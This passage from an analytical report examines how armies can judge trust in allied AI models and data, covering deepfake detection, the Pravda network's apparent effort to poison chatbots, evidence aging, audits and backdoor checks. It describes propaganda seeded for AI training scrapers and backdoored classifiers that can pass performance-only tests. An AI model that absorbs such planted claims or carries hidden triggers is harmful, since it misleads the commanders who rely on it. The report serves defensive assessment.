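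Software also has trouble detecting fakes. *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a benchmark published in 2025, collected fakes that had circulated on social media in 2024. Open-source detectors scored 45 to 50 per cent lower on it than on older test sets. In January 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, removed the watermarks from fake videos made with OpenAI's Sora and showed them to three chatbots. The chatbots failed to recognise the videos as AI-generated in 78 to 95 per cent of tests. Newer models may do better, but newer fakes may also be harder to detect.

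Written propaganda is a danger to language models, such as one that summarises reports for a headquarters. The Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin posts in dozens of languages, produces an estimated 3.6 million articles a year. Few people read the articles, so some researchers suspect that they are mainly aimed at the software that collects text for AI.

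The evidence that this works is disputed. In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated them about a third of the time. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots and reported in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* that only 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation. Eight per cent referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the claim was disputed. The researchers found little evidence of successful manipulation, and they think chatbots mostly cite the network when reliable sources have written little on the subject.

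The choice of questions probably explains part of the gap. NewsGuard's questions included some from a user who wants help writing a false story. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London think tank, found a similar pattern in October 2025. Chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources in just over a tenth of answers to neutral questions and about a quarter of answers to malicious ones.

These studies measure chatbots' answers, and many chatbots search the web while answering. A false claim may therefore come from a page the chatbot has just retrieved rather than from its weights. An army can find out which by asking the same questions with search switched off. If the false claims disappear, the army can restrict the model to approved sources instead of replacing it.

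Alyukov's explanation is less reassuring for an army than for ordinary users. A headquarters is likely to ask about a shelled village on the day after the attack, and reliable sources write far less about such events than about famous battles. The army should therefore start with a lower estimate of how often open-source claims about obscure local events are true. Fabricated pictures are the greater danger for its vehicle classifier, which doesn't read text.

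### How evidence ages

During a war, the producer can move its server and replace half of its analysts, and the enemy can capture a unit's equipment, all within weeks of an audit. An assessor can therefore give each finding less weight as it ages.

If the ally's auditor has eight favourable findings and one unfavourable, and each finding loses 10 per cent of its remaining weight every week, then after eight weeks each keeps 0.9^8, or 43 per cent, of its original weight. Together they count as 3.44 favourable findings and 0.43 unfavourable. The table uses W = 2 and a base rate of 0.5, and leaves out the discount for trust in the auditor.

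| Weeks since the audit | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Projected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 16 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.68 |

Over time, belief and disbelief both shrink, and uncertainty grows by the total they lose. The army knows less about the footage's producer, but the footage is no more suspicious than before. If the threshold is 0.80, the footage would pass on the day of the audit and fail three weeks later. The army would need an average of four new favourable items every five weeks to keep the favourable evidence at its original strength.

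The 10 per cent rate is only an illustration, and applying a single rate to all evidence would be a mistake. Evidence about the producer's staff and servers goes out of date, but the results of the army's examination of a file do not, as long as the file's hash has not changed. A finding that one analyst deliberately mislabelled tanks should keep its full weight until somebody has relabelled that analyst's frames.

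Ukraine keeps adding frames to the Avengers Labs dataset, so a check made in September does not cover those that arrived in October. If the dataset grew by 100,000 frames a week, about 14 per cent of it would be unexamined after eight weeks. A company can avoid this by training on a fixed version, but it then misses the newest footage, which may be the only footage of a new enemy vehicle.

The army should review its evidence as soon as a partner loses a headquarters, reports an intrusion or changes the people who hold its signing keys, rather than wait for the weekly deductions to reflect the change.

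### Checks that still work, and what they cost

Audits are easiest to arrange before a war. In *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, Stanley-Lockman (2021) describes test and evaluation agreements that the United States had with 11 countries, including Britain, Denmark and Germany. These agreements let the countries run tests together, pay to use each other's test facilities and send staff to work there. She argues that they would also show how willing allies are to exchange the data that AI testing needs. An army with such an agreement could use peacetime to learn an ally's labelling rules, meet its analysts and agree on how each side will report a break-in.

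These arrangements take years to set up and cover only the allies that someone expected to need. Ukraine was not on the American list in 2021. A peacetime audit also goes out of date, so its lasting value is the right to inspect again and the staff who know what to look for.

As a second protection, Britain could hold back pictures of Russian vehicles that it gathered itself and use these reference images to test every model from Avengers Labs. With 300 images of one tank, a model that normally misses 8 per cent would miss about 24 and rarely more than 33, so 48 misses would mean something was wrong. Holding images back leaves fewer for training, and collecting them takes a lot of work. A captured tank photographed on an English range also looks different from one under trees in Donetsk, so some failures will have innocent causes.

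Independent sensors can catch both decoys and false signals, as the webcams in Odesa did. A wooden launcher may look real in an ordinary image but show no engine heat in a thermal one, and an enemy who adds a heater still has to fool radar. The sensors must be separate, because two cameras on one drone share a satellite-navigation receiver, an operator and a memory card, so they can confirm what an object looks like but not where it was. Sending a second aircraft takes more flying time and risks the loss of that aircraft.

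The army can also limit how it uses a model until it has more confidence in it. The UK Ministry of Defence's September 2026 notice, *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability*, sets out a staged competition for models that detect objects for drone swarms. Companies first show how their models perform on a test dataset. Those that advance then work with military users on increasingly representative data, and the third stage begins in early 2027. The notice does not mention Avengers Labs, and the competition judges models on performance, so a backdoored model can pass. But an army could add integrity checks to each stage, such as a trigger search before the second and a label audit before the third.

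### Delay against error

Each of these checks takes time, and in war people can die while an army waits for a better classifier. An army can calculate when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose the footage has a 0.77 probability of being intact and will be useful for 20 weeks. Intact footage brings one unit of benefit a week, and corrupt footage leads to a single disaster that does 80 units of harm.

The army could wait four weeks for a test that catches half of corrupt datasets and raises no false alarms. It could also start limited use immediately, with an analyst confirming every result. Suppose limited use halves the benefit and reduces the possible loss to eight units.

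| Choice | Calculation | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Full use now | 0.77 × 20 − 0.23 × 80 | −3.0 |
| Full use after the test, if the footage passes | 0.77 × 16 − 0.115 × 80 | +3.1 |
| Limited use now | 0.77 × 10 − 0.23 × 8 | +5.9 |
| Refusal | – | 0 |

With these numbers, limited use is the best of the four options. The test is better than refusal only if it takes less than about eight weeks, because after that the lost time outweighs what the army learns. However, limited use requires enough analysts, and it is impossible for a drone that must choose its target after the enemy has jammed its radio link. Such drones are one of the main uses that Britain and Ukraine have in mind.

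How much evidence is enough also depends on who is deciding. Ukrainian units lose people every week that they go without better drones, so they may reasonably accept a model on evidence that would not satisfy a British officer. Britain is not fighting, so a two-month delay does much less harm to its own forces. The two countries could therefore be right to make different decisions about the same frames, even if they agreed on all the facts.
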